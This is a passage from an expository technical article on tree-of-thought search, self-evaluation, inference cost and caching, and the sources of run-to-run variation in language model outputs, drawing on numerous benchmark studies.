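With GPT-3.5 in place of GPT-4, tree search solved only 19% of the puzzles in the tests by Yao and colleagues. The model both proposes steps and scores them, and weakness at either could explain the result. Wang, Jain and colleagues tested this by using different models to propose and to score on the same 100 puzzles. The table also includes 100 independent chains per puzzle for comparison. The top answer is the highest-scoring one for the searches and the most frequent one for the chains.

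| Method | Proposes | Scores | Top answer correct | Any final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, keep 5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% |
| Search, keep 3 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 77% | 77% |
| Search, keep 1 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 65% | 65% |
| Search, one scoring per candidate | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 73% | 75% |
| Search, keep 5 | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 68% | 72% |
| Search, keep 5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 30% | 38% |
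| Search, keep 5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 25% | 35% |
| Search, random scores | GPT-4 | none | 0% | 4% |
| 100 chains | GPT-4 | none | 17% | 56% |
| 100 chains | GPT-3.5 | none | 4% | 46% |

Most of the drop in score comes from the proposer, because the evaluator can't select a move the proposer never generated. Using GPT-3.5 as the evaluator lowers the search's score on the top answer by 6 points, while using it as the proposer lowers the score by 44.

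But the search still needs some kind of evaluator. With random scores, the top answer was never correct, and only 4 puzzles in 100 had a correct answer among the final candidates. GPT-4 did better without any search, with 7.6% of its single chains correct. This is probably because a model writing a chain generates moves aimed at solving the puzzle, whereas a model asked for possible moves lists both good and bad ones, which the evaluator then has to sort.

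Some of the original settings look wasteful. Keeping three partial solutions did as well as keeping five, and scoring each candidate once did almost as well as scoring it three times. Wang, Jain and colleagues call the loss from single scoring significant, but on the top answer it was 1 point, or one puzzle out of 100.

They also conclude that with GPT-3.5 a simpler method beats tree search by a considerable margin. That depends on how the user picks an answer. If the user checks every final answer with a calculator, 100 chains solve 46% of the puzzles and the search solves 35%. Without a calculator, the most frequent answer among the chains is correct on only 4% of the puzzles, because so few chains are correct, while the search's top answer is correct on 25%. With GPT-4, the search does better either way.

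### Two different bills for the same search

Wang, Jain and colleagues paid $159.87 for 100 puzzles when GPT-4 both proposed steps and scored them, and $33.53 when GPT-3.5 did the scoring. They reported success rates of 76% and 72% respectively, counting a puzzle as solved if any of the final answers was right. GPT-3.5 cost between a fifteenth and a thirtieth as much per token as GPT-4, so the saving suggests that scoring had made up more than four-fifths of the original bill.

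The larger sum comes to $1.60 per puzzle, more than twice the $0.74 that Yao and colleagues reported for a search of the same width. Neither group explains the difference. The price per token was the same, but Wang, Jain and colleagues used a later version of GPT-4 and mostly a temperature of 1, while the official code uses 0.7. Either change could have produced longer replies or more candidates.

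The difference may also come from how the scoring prompts were billed. Each candidate gets three scores from the same prompt, and if a program requests them separately, the prompt is billed three times. Tripling the input in the estimate above gives 3 × $0.41 + $0.33 = $1.56, which is close to the larger figure. This is only a guess, and the cost formula that Wang, Jain and colleagues use counts a shared prompt once. Still, two teams can run nominally the same search on the same puzzles and get bills that differ by a factor of two, so a published price for tree search is only a rough guide.

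### Can a model tell when it is wrong?

In the Game of 24, the evaluator can use arithmetic to check whether a position can still reach 24. Most questions have no such test. Wang, Jain and colleagues measured how well GPT-4 judged its own answers on five benchmarks by asking it, yes or no, whether each answer was correct.

The first two columns of the table give their results. The last two, calculated from those results, show how much a user would gain by keeping only the answers GPT-4 approved.

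| Benchmark | Right answers it approved | Wrong answers it rejected | Correct before filtering | Correct after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 91% | 46% | 55% | 67% |
| TheoremQA | 95% | 23% | 44% | 49% |
| GSM8K | 99% | 16% | 93% | 94% |
| CommonsenseQA | 99% | 6% | 91% | 91% |
| HotpotQA | 99% | 3% | 67% | 67% |

GPT-4 approved nearly all of its own answers. On MATH it caught almost half of its mistakes, so its approval was some evidence that an answer was correct. It caught only 6% of them on CommonsenseQA and 3% on HotpotQA, where filtering out the answers it rejected would have made practically no difference.

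A search with such an evaluator has little basis for choosing one branch over another. Random scores ruined the result in the Game of 24, but a weak evaluator need not do so on commonsense questions, because most of the answers are right to begin with. The user would mainly pay for many more calls and get about the same accuracy. The 1-point gain on StrategyQA is consistent with this. So is another test by Wang, Jain and colleagues, which weighted each self-consistency vote by the model's confidence in it. Weighted voting beat ordinary voting on GSM8K and MATH but did worse on the other three benchmarks.

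This comparison calls for caution because GPT-4 was judging complete answers, whereas a search mostly judges partial ones, and because it gave a one-word verdict without reasoning first. Reasoning first doesn't seem to help much, though. On a mixed set of 160 right and wrong answers written by GPT-3.5, it raised GPT-4's accuracy as a judge from 78.8% to 79.4%.

The form of the question mattered more. On MATH, GPT-4 rejected 46% of its wrong answers when asked for a yes or no, but only 15% when asked for a score from 1 to 10 and 12% when asked for a probability. Using numerical scores in a search may therefore make the model a much worse evaluator than it would be with yes-or-no questions.

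All of these results come from older models, and a newer model may well judge its own work better. The rejection rates are evidence about what limited tree search in 2023, but they can't be applied to current models.

### A whole search in one reply

Much of the cost of tree search comes from calling the model repeatedly, since it has to read a prompt again for every call. *Algorithm of Thoughts* (Sel, Al-Tawaha and colleagues, 2024) had the model write out the entire search in a single reply. The prompt contains worked examples that include failed attempts. One example, for the numbers 8, 6, 4 and 4, shows several first moves with a step or two after each, including moves that are abandoned because they lead nowhere, and ends with a move that works.

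The model then imitates this on a new puzzle. Given 11, 10, 5 and 1, it tried several openings before 11 + 1 = 12. It then tried 12 + 10 and 12 − 10, rejected both, and found that 12 × 10 = 120 and 120 / 5 = 24. The search uses no separate program to track the tree and no separate calls to score the positions.

Sel and colleagues report that searching within a single reply outperformed tree search with far fewer tokens. Ordinary tree search uses a program to keep the best five positions. In a single reply, the model has to keep track of positions itself as well as propose and judge them, and it may skip a promising branch without anyone noticing. The method also still needs examples of a search for each kind of problem.

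### Caching and running calls in parallel

Another way to save money is to run the same search without repeating work. Different moves often lead to the same numbers. In the example with 4, 9, 10 and 13, two routes arrived at 4 and 6, and a simple program would score that pair twice. In the tutorial's run, two of the five surviving positions were identical (1, 1 and 8), and GPT-4 proposed the same four moves for each.

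*Framework of Thoughts* is software that stores the result of each call, reuses it when the same input comes up again, and runs independent calls at the same time. Fricke and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o on the same 100 puzzles:

| How the search ran | Cost per puzzle | Time per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| One call at a time, no stored results | 29.6 cents | 782 seconds |
| Parallel calls, no stored results | 29.6 cents | 31 seconds |
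| Parallel calls, results stored within each puzzle | 25.1 cents | 30 seconds |
| Parallel calls, results stored across all puzzles | 16.1 cents | 22 seconds |

The time saving is the more useful result, since any tree search with independent branches can run them in parallel. It cuts the time for one puzzle from thirteen minutes, which is too long for almost any use, to half a minute, which may be acceptable. The cost saving depends on the task. Most of it came from sharing results across puzzles, which works in the Game of 24 because small sets of small numbers keep recurring. The saving on a single puzzle would be 15%. When the team applied tree search to sorting lists of 128 numbers, storing results saved nothing because none recurred.

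Fricke and colleagues also used the software to search for better settings on 200 other puzzles. The new settings used 11 proposals per position instead of 8, fewer scorings in the later steps, and kept three candidates instead of five after the second step. Accuracy rose from 63% to 66%, a difference of three puzzles that could easily be chance. The cost fell from 16.1 to 12.3 cents per puzzle, or from 29.6 to 25.2 without stored results. The search cost $153.56, so at a saving of 3.8 cents per puzzle, it would take about 4,000 puzzles to recoup.

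### How much of the tree is necessary?

Azarmehr and colleagues asked what the best possible search would look like. They start with a simple model of why backtracking helps. A solution takes n steps, and at each step the language model has an even chance of making the right move or reaching a dead end. A single chain succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ, which for ten steps is 1 in 1,024. Sampling k independent chains raises this to at most k/2ⁿ, so a ten-step problem would need hundreds of chains for a reasonable chance of success.

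A search that detects a dead end can go back one step and try again. On average, it needs two attempts per step, or 2n for an n-step solution and 20 for a ten-step one. Its advantage over independent chains grows with the length of the solution.

To find the best search in general, Azarmehr and colleagues define OPT(x) as the expected number of further steps that an ideal search would need from a partial solution x. In the example, OPT is 2 for a position one move from the end and 4 for a position two moves from it. The best procedure is then very simple:

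1. Start with the original problem as the current position x.
2. Have the model generate one next step, which gives a new position g.
3. If OPT(g) is lower than OPT(x), make g the current position. Otherwise discard it.
4. Repeat until the problem is solved.

"Caterpillar of Thoughts" proves that no other search reaches the solution in fewer steps on average than its procedure. The procedure never needs more than one current position, so keeping five is unnecessary if the scores are exact. The tree it produces is a single path with discarded attempts branching off it, a shape known as a caterpillar.

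Real evaluators can only estimate OPT. The paper also proves that if their errors are random and independent, the search can remain efficient by scoring each position several times and combining the results. It also proves that if the errors can follow any pattern, even small ones can, in the worst case, force a search to take exponentially more steps than the ideal one. Scoring a position three times therefore helps only with random errors. Like voting, it can't correct a misjudgement that the model makes every time.

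Because the estimates are unreliable, the version that Azarmehr and colleagues tested is more cautious than the ideal procedure. It remembers every position it has found and picks the next one at random, with a strong preference for those that seem close to a solution. It also stops as soon as it reaches 24. They ran it with GPT-4 on the usual 100 puzzles:

| Method | Puzzles solved | Average tokens, input and output |
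|---|---|---|
| Tree-of-thought search, keep 5 | 74% | 19,200 |
| Caterpillar search, up to 10 rounds | 78% | 14,200 |
| Caterpillar search, up to 15 rounds | 81% | 15,300 |

The longer version used 20% fewer tokens than tree-of-thought search and solved seven more puzzles out of 100. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, which got two runs at each puzzle and succeeded if either found a solution, while tree-of-thought search's 74% comes from a single run. The seven-puzzle difference could also be partly luck. The token saving is easier to believe, because a search that can stop early avoids the work that breadth-first search does after finding an answer.

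Azarmehr and colleagues also tested both methods on 20 small crosswords, with 20 search steps for each method. Caterpillar search got 50.0% of the words right using 66,800 tokens per crossword, and tree-of-thought search got 39.5% using 73,400. Caterpillar search completed three of the crosswords, and tree-of-thought search completed one.

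## Why the same question can get different answers

Yao and colleagues' tree search solved 74% of its Game of 24 puzzles, but only 69% when Princeton NLP reran it. Random sampling probably explains part of the difference, since the code uses a temperature of 0.7. Answers can also change at temperature 0, because computers round their sums and don't always add the same numbers in the same order. Both effects occur even when two requests are identical. Rewording or reformatting the prompt changes the input, so even a perfectly repeatable system could give a different answer.

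### Random sampling

At any temperature above 0, the software picks each token by generating a random number between 0 and 1. Each possible token covers a stretch of that range as long as its probability, and the software picks the token whose stretch contains the number.

The table shows one such choice. The probabilities at T = 1 come from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), which lists the five most likely tokens at one point in a model's reply, presumably right after the word "I". The other columns come from raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the five results to add up to 100%.

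| Next token | T = 0 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| know | 100% | 56.0% | 53.4% | 49.8% | 39.8% |
| have | 0% | 43.6% | 44.7% | 44.0% | 37.4% |
| need | 0% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 10.1% |
| 'm | 0% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| 've | 0% | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 3.9% |

(The table leaves out the rest of the vocabulary, which shares 0.2% at T = 1 and would take a larger share at T = 2.)

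At T = 1, a random number below 0.498 gives "know", and one between 0.498 and 0.938 gives "have". Lowering the temperature soon makes unlikely words very rare, but it has little effect on the choice between words with similar probabilities. At T = 0.5, "need" has almost disappeared, while the model still picks "have" in 44% of draws. The temperature would have to fall to about 0.03 before the model picked "know" in 99% of them.

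Two runs that reach this point at T = 0.5 pick the same token about half the time. If a reply contains ten choices this close, the chance that two runs match on all of them is about 1 in 1,000.

Most of these differences are harmless. For example, a sentence that starts with "I know" can lead to the same reasoning as one that starts with "I have". But each token becomes input for all the later ones, so a single token can decide the answer. In the bike trip problem from the self-consistency paper, a chain that has reached "60 − 20" gives the wrong answer, 40, if the next token is an equals sign, but the right answer, 25, if it first subtracts another 15.

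A program can repeat the same draws by fixing the seed, the number a computer uses to generate its random numbers. But *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) notes that most commercial services either don't let users set a seed or don't keep results the same when their infrastructure changes. The paper also reports that scores still varied at temperature 0, where a seed should make no difference.

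### Sums that depend on their order

Computers store most numbers to a fixed number of significant digits and round after every addition. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains the consequences with an imaginary computer that keeps three digits. Suppose it adds 1230, 4, 4 and 4, whose exact sum is 1242.

- One after another: 1230 + 4 = 1234, which rounds to 1230. The same thing happens with the other two 4s, so the result is 1230.
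- In pairs: 1230 + 4 again rounds to 1230, and 4 + 4 = 8. Then 1230 + 8 = 1238, which rounds to 1240.

In real models too, the order in which numbers are added can change the result. Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit number format with between two and three decimal digits of precision. Yuan and colleagues give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, adding the two small numbers first gives 1.0078, but adding 1 to 0.0016 and then adding 0.0027 gives exactly 1. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same result for these numbers.

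A common explanation for why the order changes between two identical requests is that a GPU, the type of chip that runs most models, does many calculations at once and they finish in an unpredictable order. Yuan and colleagues give a version of this explanation, but Thinking Machines Lab argues that it is wrong for language models. Its evidence is quite convincing. It had a GPU multiply the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times, and the results were identical every time.

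A server groups requests into batches to use its GPUs efficiently, and the size of a batch varies with the number of people using the service. The software then picks the fastest way to divide the work for that size.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, illustrate this with a GPU that has two processing units and needs the sum of a, b, c and d for one request:

1. If the request is alone, there is little work to go round. One unit adds a + b while the other adds c + d, and the GPU combines the results as (a + b) + (c + d).
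2. If the request is in a batch of four, there is enough work to give each unit whole requests. One unit therefore adds a + b + c + d from left to right.

If the three-digit computer is adding 1230, 4, 4 and 4, the request would get 1240 when it is alone and 1230 when it is in the batch. The sum depends on how many other requests there are, not on their content.

A language model performs sums like this throughout its computation, and the small errors carry through to the probabilities of the next token. They usually don't change the output of greedy decoding, because the leading token is far enough ahead. In the case shown in the table above, the lead was too small. In one run, "know" had 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%, so greedy decoding produced "know". In another run on the same question, "have" had 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%, so it produced "have".

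### How far greedy runs drift apart

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies began with the same 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are correct, so the test measured repeatability rather than accuracy.

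Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, found a similar pattern across 350 requests. They ran the requests through Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then again on a busy server, and compared the first 512 tokens of each pair of replies. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and some pairs matched completely. After the first difference, though, most pairs had almost no matching tokens at the same positions.

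Yuan and colleagues measured how this affects accuracy. They ran four small models, two of them reasoning models, with greedy decoding on 12 setups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy between setups, in percentage points, on MATH-500 and on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems. The last column gives the standard deviation of the reply length for the same problem.

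| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH-500, BF16 | MATH-500, FP32 | Reply length in tokens, AIME'24, BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 119 |

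One AIME'24 problem is worth 3.3 points, so the 9.15 points amount to fewer than three problems. On MATH-500, changing the setup changed some part of the same model's reply to 99.6% of the questions, but its accuracy varied by only about a point. Most changes in a reply don't affect its final answer, and those that make a wrong answer right partly offset those that make a right answer wrong.

These figures also reflect changes of hardware, so they may overstate how much answers vary when someone sends the same request twice to one server. But users of a commercial service usually can't tell which hardware handles their requests.

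Reasoning models' answers probably vary more because they are longer. Yuan and colleagues allowed reasoning models up to 32,768 tokens per reply and the other models only 2,048, so there were many more chances for a token to change. The top candidates for the next token also seem to be nearly tied more often in reasoning models. *MarginGate* (2026) describes software that rechecks the computation only at these near-ties. To make replies repeatable, it had to recheck 19% of steps with Llama-3.1-8B, but 50% with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

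### What repeatable arithmetic costs

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the routines that add up numbers so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch size. All 1,000 replies about Feynman were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a popular open-source server program, built on this work.

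On a shared server, the slowdown affects everyone. Gond and colleagues tested a server generating 931 tokens per second for 11 requests. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower routines, and the speed dropped to 415 tokens per second. Their alternative, LLM-42, generates text at full speed, then rechecks it in blocks of a fixed size for the requests that need repeatable answers. If a token doesn't match, the model resumes from the last one that did. More than half of the requests never needed this correction.

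CoRun, Zhao and colleagues' system, keeps the fast routines but pads each batch with dummy entries while the model generates text, so the batch size never changes. In one test, each step of a batch took 19.4 milliseconds with ordinary software, 88.4 with the rewritten routines and 32.6 with CoRun. These newer methods remove much of the slowdown that comes with repeatability, but not all of it.

Greater precision is another solution. With FP32, the rounding errors are so small that they rarely change a token, but Yuan and colleagues report that FP32 takes twice the memory and time of BF16. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the model in 16 bits and converts each part to 32 bits just before using it. It needs 34% less memory than full FP32 and is nearly as repeatable.

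Fixing the order of the sums on one type of GPU doesn't guarantee the same answer on another. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents a method that guarantees this across GPU types by restricting the model to a type of calculation that follows the same rounding standard on every chip. Only whoever runs the server can apply these fixes, so customers of a commercial service can't.

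### Wording and format

Older models could be very sensitive to details of a prompt that no human reader would care about. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of few-shot prompts, such as capitalization, spacing, punctuation and whether the options were labelled with letters or Roman numerals. They tried ten formats on each of 53 tasks. The median gap in accuracy between the best and worst format was 7.5 points, and it reached 76 points for Llama-2-13B on one task.

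The format could even change which model looked better. When either Llama-2-13B or the larger Llama-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one format, switching to a second format gave the other model a lead of at least 2 points 14% of the time.

Some of this sensitivity may come from the scoring. Sclar and colleagues mostly compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the permitted options and counted the most probable one as its answer, rather than letting the model write an answer. If a format makes the model likely to begin with "The answer is", this method may compare several very unlikely continuations.

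In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 versions of each prompt. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the prompt versions when a program compared the probabilities the model gave each option, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the model wrote its answer instead and a second model judged whether it matched the correct one, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points and the average accuracy was 90%.

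That comparison changes two things at once, because the model also writes its own reply. But the results on MATH also suggest that scoring matters. The scoring program for MATH could recognize different ways of writing the same expression, and accuracy varied little between prompts whether the program or the judge scored the answers.

Judge models also add some instability. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two wordings of the instructions for picking the better of two replies. One judge model picked the same reply under both wordings on 8 of 10 questions, and another did so on 7 of 10. This is a very small sample, and checking an answer against a known solution should be easier than choosing between two replies. Hua and colleagues also had people check the answers, and the human verdicts closely matched the judge's.

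The human check also shows that a stable average can hide changes on individual questions. For 27% of the questions, the model was right with some of the 12 versions of the prompt and wrong with others. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, this happened for 48%. Hua and colleagues conclude that wording has a minimal effect on correctness. That seems right for average accuracy but too strong for individual questions, although some of the changes may have come from rounding rather than the wording.

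*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) still describes sensitivity to prompts as a well-documented problem, though much of the evidence it cites comes from older models. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) examined 140,000 replies from four models and found that the effect of the requested output format differed sharply between them. It measured the format's effect on accuracy separately from its effect on the share of replies that a program could read, which helps show whether a model got the question wrong or only failed to follow the format.

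Evidence is mixed on whether users need to find the right phrase to prompt chain-of-thought. In 2022, Kojima and colleagues found that "Let's think step by step" scored 21 points higher than "Let's think" on one benchmark. But in an appendix to their 2024 paper, Sprague and colleagues compared four common chain-of-thought phrases on seven datasets and found very little difference on average, with no phrase consistently the best.

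Several things could explain the contrast. The appendix covers only one model, Llama 3.1 8B, whose developers had trained it to write out reasoning by default, so it may have needed little prompting. All four phrases were established ways to ask for reasoning, while Kojima and colleagues also tried weak and misleading ones. Sprague and colleagues adapted their scoring programs to each model and dataset so that few answers went unread, which would remove some of the apparent sensitivity that Hua and colleagues found. The test is decent evidence that which sensible chain-of-thought phrase is used matters little for a model of this kind, but the wording of the request for a direct answer can still affect the measured gain from chain-of-thought.

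### Many calls, many chances to diverge

A tree search on the Game of 24 makes about 235 calls per puzzle. If each call had a 1% chance of coming out differently in a second run, at least one would differ 91% of the time. An early difference can change the input to later calls. If the evaluator writes "sure" once where it wrote "likely" before, the position's score rises by 19 points. That may be enough to put it among the five positions the program keeps, and the search then never explores the one it displaced.

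But methods that make many calls can also average out the differences between calls. In the earlier example of a two-answer question, each chain has a 60% chance of being right, and a vote over 41 chains has about a 90% chance. Two single chains give different answers 48% of the time, but two such votes disagree less than 20% of the time, even if no two chains match word for word. If each chain has a 50% chance of being right, voting doesn't help, and two votes disagree half the time, just as two single chains do.

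Averaging over repeated runs also makes benchmark scores steadier. Yuan and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME'24 at a temperature of 0.7 in six BF16 setups. The standard deviation of its average accuracy between setups was 1.72 points with 16 runs and 0.37 points with 64. Four times as many independent runs should only halve the spread, so part of that drop was probably luck. For the other three models, the spread shrank by a factor of 1.4 to 4.

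A tree search scores each position several times and keeps several positions, so one bad score needn't ruin the result. But it also gives runs more chances to diverge, and which effect is larger depends on the method. Potamitis and colleagues found that results varied less between runs with breadth-first tree search than with a single chain of thought, but varied more with self-consistency than with either.

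## How much accuracy and cost change from run to run

Potamitis and colleagues found that self-consistency varied more than a single chain of thought. This is odd, because a vote should average out the differences between chains. How much the result means depends on how they set up the study and measured variation.

They compared ten prompting methods on the same small model, GPT-4.1 nano, running each up to 30 times on six benchmarks. In a second experiment, they gave the same questions directly to 12 models. The benchmarks were the Game of 24, HotpotQA, SciBench (college science problems), HumanEval (short programming tasks), a sample of Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many fields), and a task that requires writing a sonnet with a set rhyme scheme and three given words.

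### What six of the methods scored and cost

In the table, a run is one pass through one benchmark, and the figures are averages over the benchmarks. The last column shows how far a run's cost typically was from the method's average. Fleet of Agents is a search method that works on several partial solutions at once, copying the promising ones and dropping the weak ones.

| Method | Accuracy (95% confidence interval) | Cost per run | Typical deviation in cost |
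|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 10.6% (10–12) | 0.5 cents | 3.4% |
| Chain-of-thought | 27.6% (25–30) | 1.3 cents | 4.5% |
| Self-consistency | 22.8% (21–24) | 6.8 cents | 0.8% |
| Tree-of-thought search, depth-first | 12.7% (10–14) | 10.3 cents | 4.0% |
| Tree-of-thought search, breadth-first | 40.7% (38–44) | 43.7 cents | 4.6% |
| Fleet of Agents | 45.8% (43–48) | 32.3 cents | 3.5% |

(For depth-first search, the paper's main results give 9%.)

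Breadth-first search scored 13 points higher than chain-of-thought and cost 33 times as much, though still less than a cent per question. Fleet of Agents scored higher than breadth-first search and cost less.

Depth-first search cost eight times as much as chain-of-thought and scored less than half as well. The low score is probably due to a fault in the setup rather than the method. Its scores collapsed on three benchmarks where other methods using the same model reached up to 47%, which Potamitis and colleagues blame on a mismatch in the answer format. The low score for self-consistency is also suspect, since a vote over several chains should rarely do worse than one chain. After the team improved its prompts and the software that reads the answers, self-consistency scored slightly higher than chain-of-thought, at 41.0% against 39.8%.

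Money was usually better spent on a better model than on a more elaborate method. For every method that cost more than chain-of-thought, at least one model answering directly scored higher for the same cost or less. Price was a poor guide to how well a model would score. DeepSeek-R1 was the most expensive model, at $1.27 per run, and had the second-lowest score, partly because it scored zero in all ten of its sonnet runs.

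### Run noise and global noise

A five-point change means something different on an easy benchmark than on a hard one. Potamitis and colleagues therefore convert the score x of each run on a benchmark b into a z-score:

z = (x − μ_b) / σ_b

Here μ_b and σ_b are the mean and standard deviation of all the scores on that benchmark, from every system in the comparison. The z-scores then give two measures for each system:

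- Run noise is the variance of the system's z-scores within one benchmark, averaged over the benchmarks.
- Global noise is the variance of all the system's z-scores, with the benchmarks pooled.

Suppose a method has z-scores of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 in three runs on one benchmark, and −0.9, −1.0 and −1.1 on another. Its run noise is 0.01 and its global noise is about 1.2. Global noise is high because the method does well on one benchmark and badly on the other. That difference appears in every run, so only run noise measures how much the results change when the method is rerun.

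Dividing by σ_b makes a system's run noise depend on which other systems are in the comparison. On the Game of 24, scores had a standard deviation of 7 points across the prompting methods and 40 points across the models. If one system's runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, its run noise is about (2/7)² = 0.08 in the first comparison and (2/40)² = 0.0025 in the second, even though the system behaves the same in both.

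Potamitis and colleagues also report a relative error, which is the average distance of a run from the system's mean score, divided by that mean. It can be very large when the mean is close to zero. A score that alternates between 1% and 3% has a relative error of 50%, compared with 2% for a score that alternates between 49% and 51%. On benchmarks where a method scored below 5%, its relative error was on average about 112 times its run noise. For scores between 20% and 50%, the two were about equal.

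### Is search less stable than a single chain?

In Potamitis and colleagues' main table, accuracy varies less from run to run with breadth-first search than with chain-of-thought, and self-consistency varies the most of all the methods. Yet they write that search amplifies variation between runs.

The values in that table are also hard to trust. They range from 1.2 to 8.1, but by the definition above, their average across all methods can't be much more than 1, because the variation within each method is only part of the total variation that σ_b measures. The values may be percentages, but the range given in the appendix is too narrow for percentages as well.

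The methods rank differently by the width of their confidence intervals, which is about 3 points for self-consistency (13% of its average score), 5 for chain-of-thought (18%) and 6 for breadth-first search (15%). Self-consistency is the steadiest of the three by this measure, as one would expect from a vote, although it is the noisiest by another. ReasonBENCH doesn't establish that search makes accuracy less stable.

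Accuracy seems to differ little between runs. Across the prompting methods, the run an answer came from explained only 1.2% of the variation in whether individual answers were right. Individual answers may still have changed often between runs without changing the average accuracy.

From run to run, the cost of breadth-first search varied much more than the cost of chain-of-thought in cents, but about the same in percentages. A run of breadth-first search typically differed from its average cost of 43.7 cents by 4.6%, or 2 cents. A run of chain-of-thought typically differed from its average of 1.3 cents by 4.5%, or 0.06 cents. Self-consistency had the most predictable cost, probably because the lengths of several independent chains average out.

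The cost of a single question is much harder to predict than the cost of a whole benchmark. In the comparison of models, costs typically deviated from the average by 58% to 125%. The figure for GPT-4.1 nano was 90%, but in the comparison of methods, the cost of its direct answers deviated by only 3.4%. The larger figures most likely describe individual questions, some of which need far longer answers than others.

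Reasoning models make budgeting even harder because the amount of hidden reasoning they do before answering varies. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) cites research in which repeated calls with the same question differed substantially in cost. In that research, the model with the lower price per token cost more overall in about a third of 336 comparisons.

### Four attempts to find the cause

Potamitis and colleagues changed four things to see what affected the average score and what affected the variation around it.

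They first ran three methods at temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7. Results varied about as much between runs at temperature 0 as at 0.7, and in several cases more. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, also found that temperature 0 didn't make results steadier for coding agents, in which a model inspects and edits software over many steps. It also cut one agent's success rate from 31.4% to 20.4%. Lowering the temperature is therefore a poor way to stabilize results, at least when the task takes many steps.

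The team then clarified the prompts and improved the software that extracts answers:

| Method | Original prompts | Improved prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 10.6% | 31.3% |
| Chain-of-thought | 27.6% | 39.8% |
| Self-consistency | 22.8% | 41.0% |
| Tree-of-thought search, depth-first | 12.7% | 17.7% |
| Tree-of-thought search, breadth-first | 40.7% | 50.6% |
| Fleet of Agents | 45.8% | 54.6% |

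All ten methods scored higher with the new prompts, but the confidence intervals stayed about as wide. The December 2025 version of the paper reported that the new prompts also reduced variation, but the 2026 revision drops that claim.

The improved prompts also halved the CoT gain, from 17.0 points to 8.5, because they helped direct answers more than chains of thought. Presumably, the software couldn't read the format of many of the original direct answers. Repeated runs would not have revealed this, since the same fault recurs every time.

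In the Game of 24, the team replaced the usual scoring of partial solutions with a perfect evaluator, which based its scores on the true answer. All three search methods tested then scored higher on average and varied less between runs. This fits the earlier evidence that search depends on its evaluator, but a perfect evaluator helps only on tasks where a program can check partial solutions.

Finally, the team had three reasoning models (GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash) answer at low, medium and high reasoning effort, with ten runs at each setting. More effort didn't make the scores more consistent, but in each of three pairs of OpenAI models, the larger one scored higher and varied less, though some variation remained.

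### Wrong winners and bad runs

When scores vary from run to run, comparing two systems on one run each can make the worse one look better. The head-to-head win rate is the share of such comparisons in which the system with the better average comes out ahead. Potamitis and colleagues report a rate of 77%, so the other system wins almost a quarter of the time.

If both systems' scores are normally distributed with the same spread, a win rate of 77% means their averages differ by about one standard deviation of single-run scores. Comparing averages over ten runs each would raise the win rate to 99%.

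Potamitis and colleagues also counted the runs that cost more than the median run on the same benchmark and scored below the median score. These made up 23% of breadth-first search runs, 25% of depth-first runs, 13% of Fleet of Agents runs and none of the chain-of-thought runs.

However, the test mostly flags expensive methods. Almost every run of breadth-first search cost more than the median, so its failure rate is just the share of its runs that scored poorly. Chain-of-thought scored below the median in 35% of its runs, but none of those runs failed the test because none cost more than the median.

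A fairer version compares each run with the same method's usual results on that benchmark. It counts a run only if its score was at least two standard deviations below the average score and its cost at least two above the average cost. That happened in about 0.5% of breadth-first runs, or one run in 180, and never with chain-of-thought.

More expensive runs of the same method sometimes scored worse. For sonnets written with breadth-first search, the correlation between a run's cost and its score was −0.91, perhaps because a search continues for longer when it fails to find a good answer. This was the strongest such correlation for any of the methods, so it isn't typical, but it is a reason not to take high cost as a sign of careful reasoning.

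### Small mathematics benchmarks

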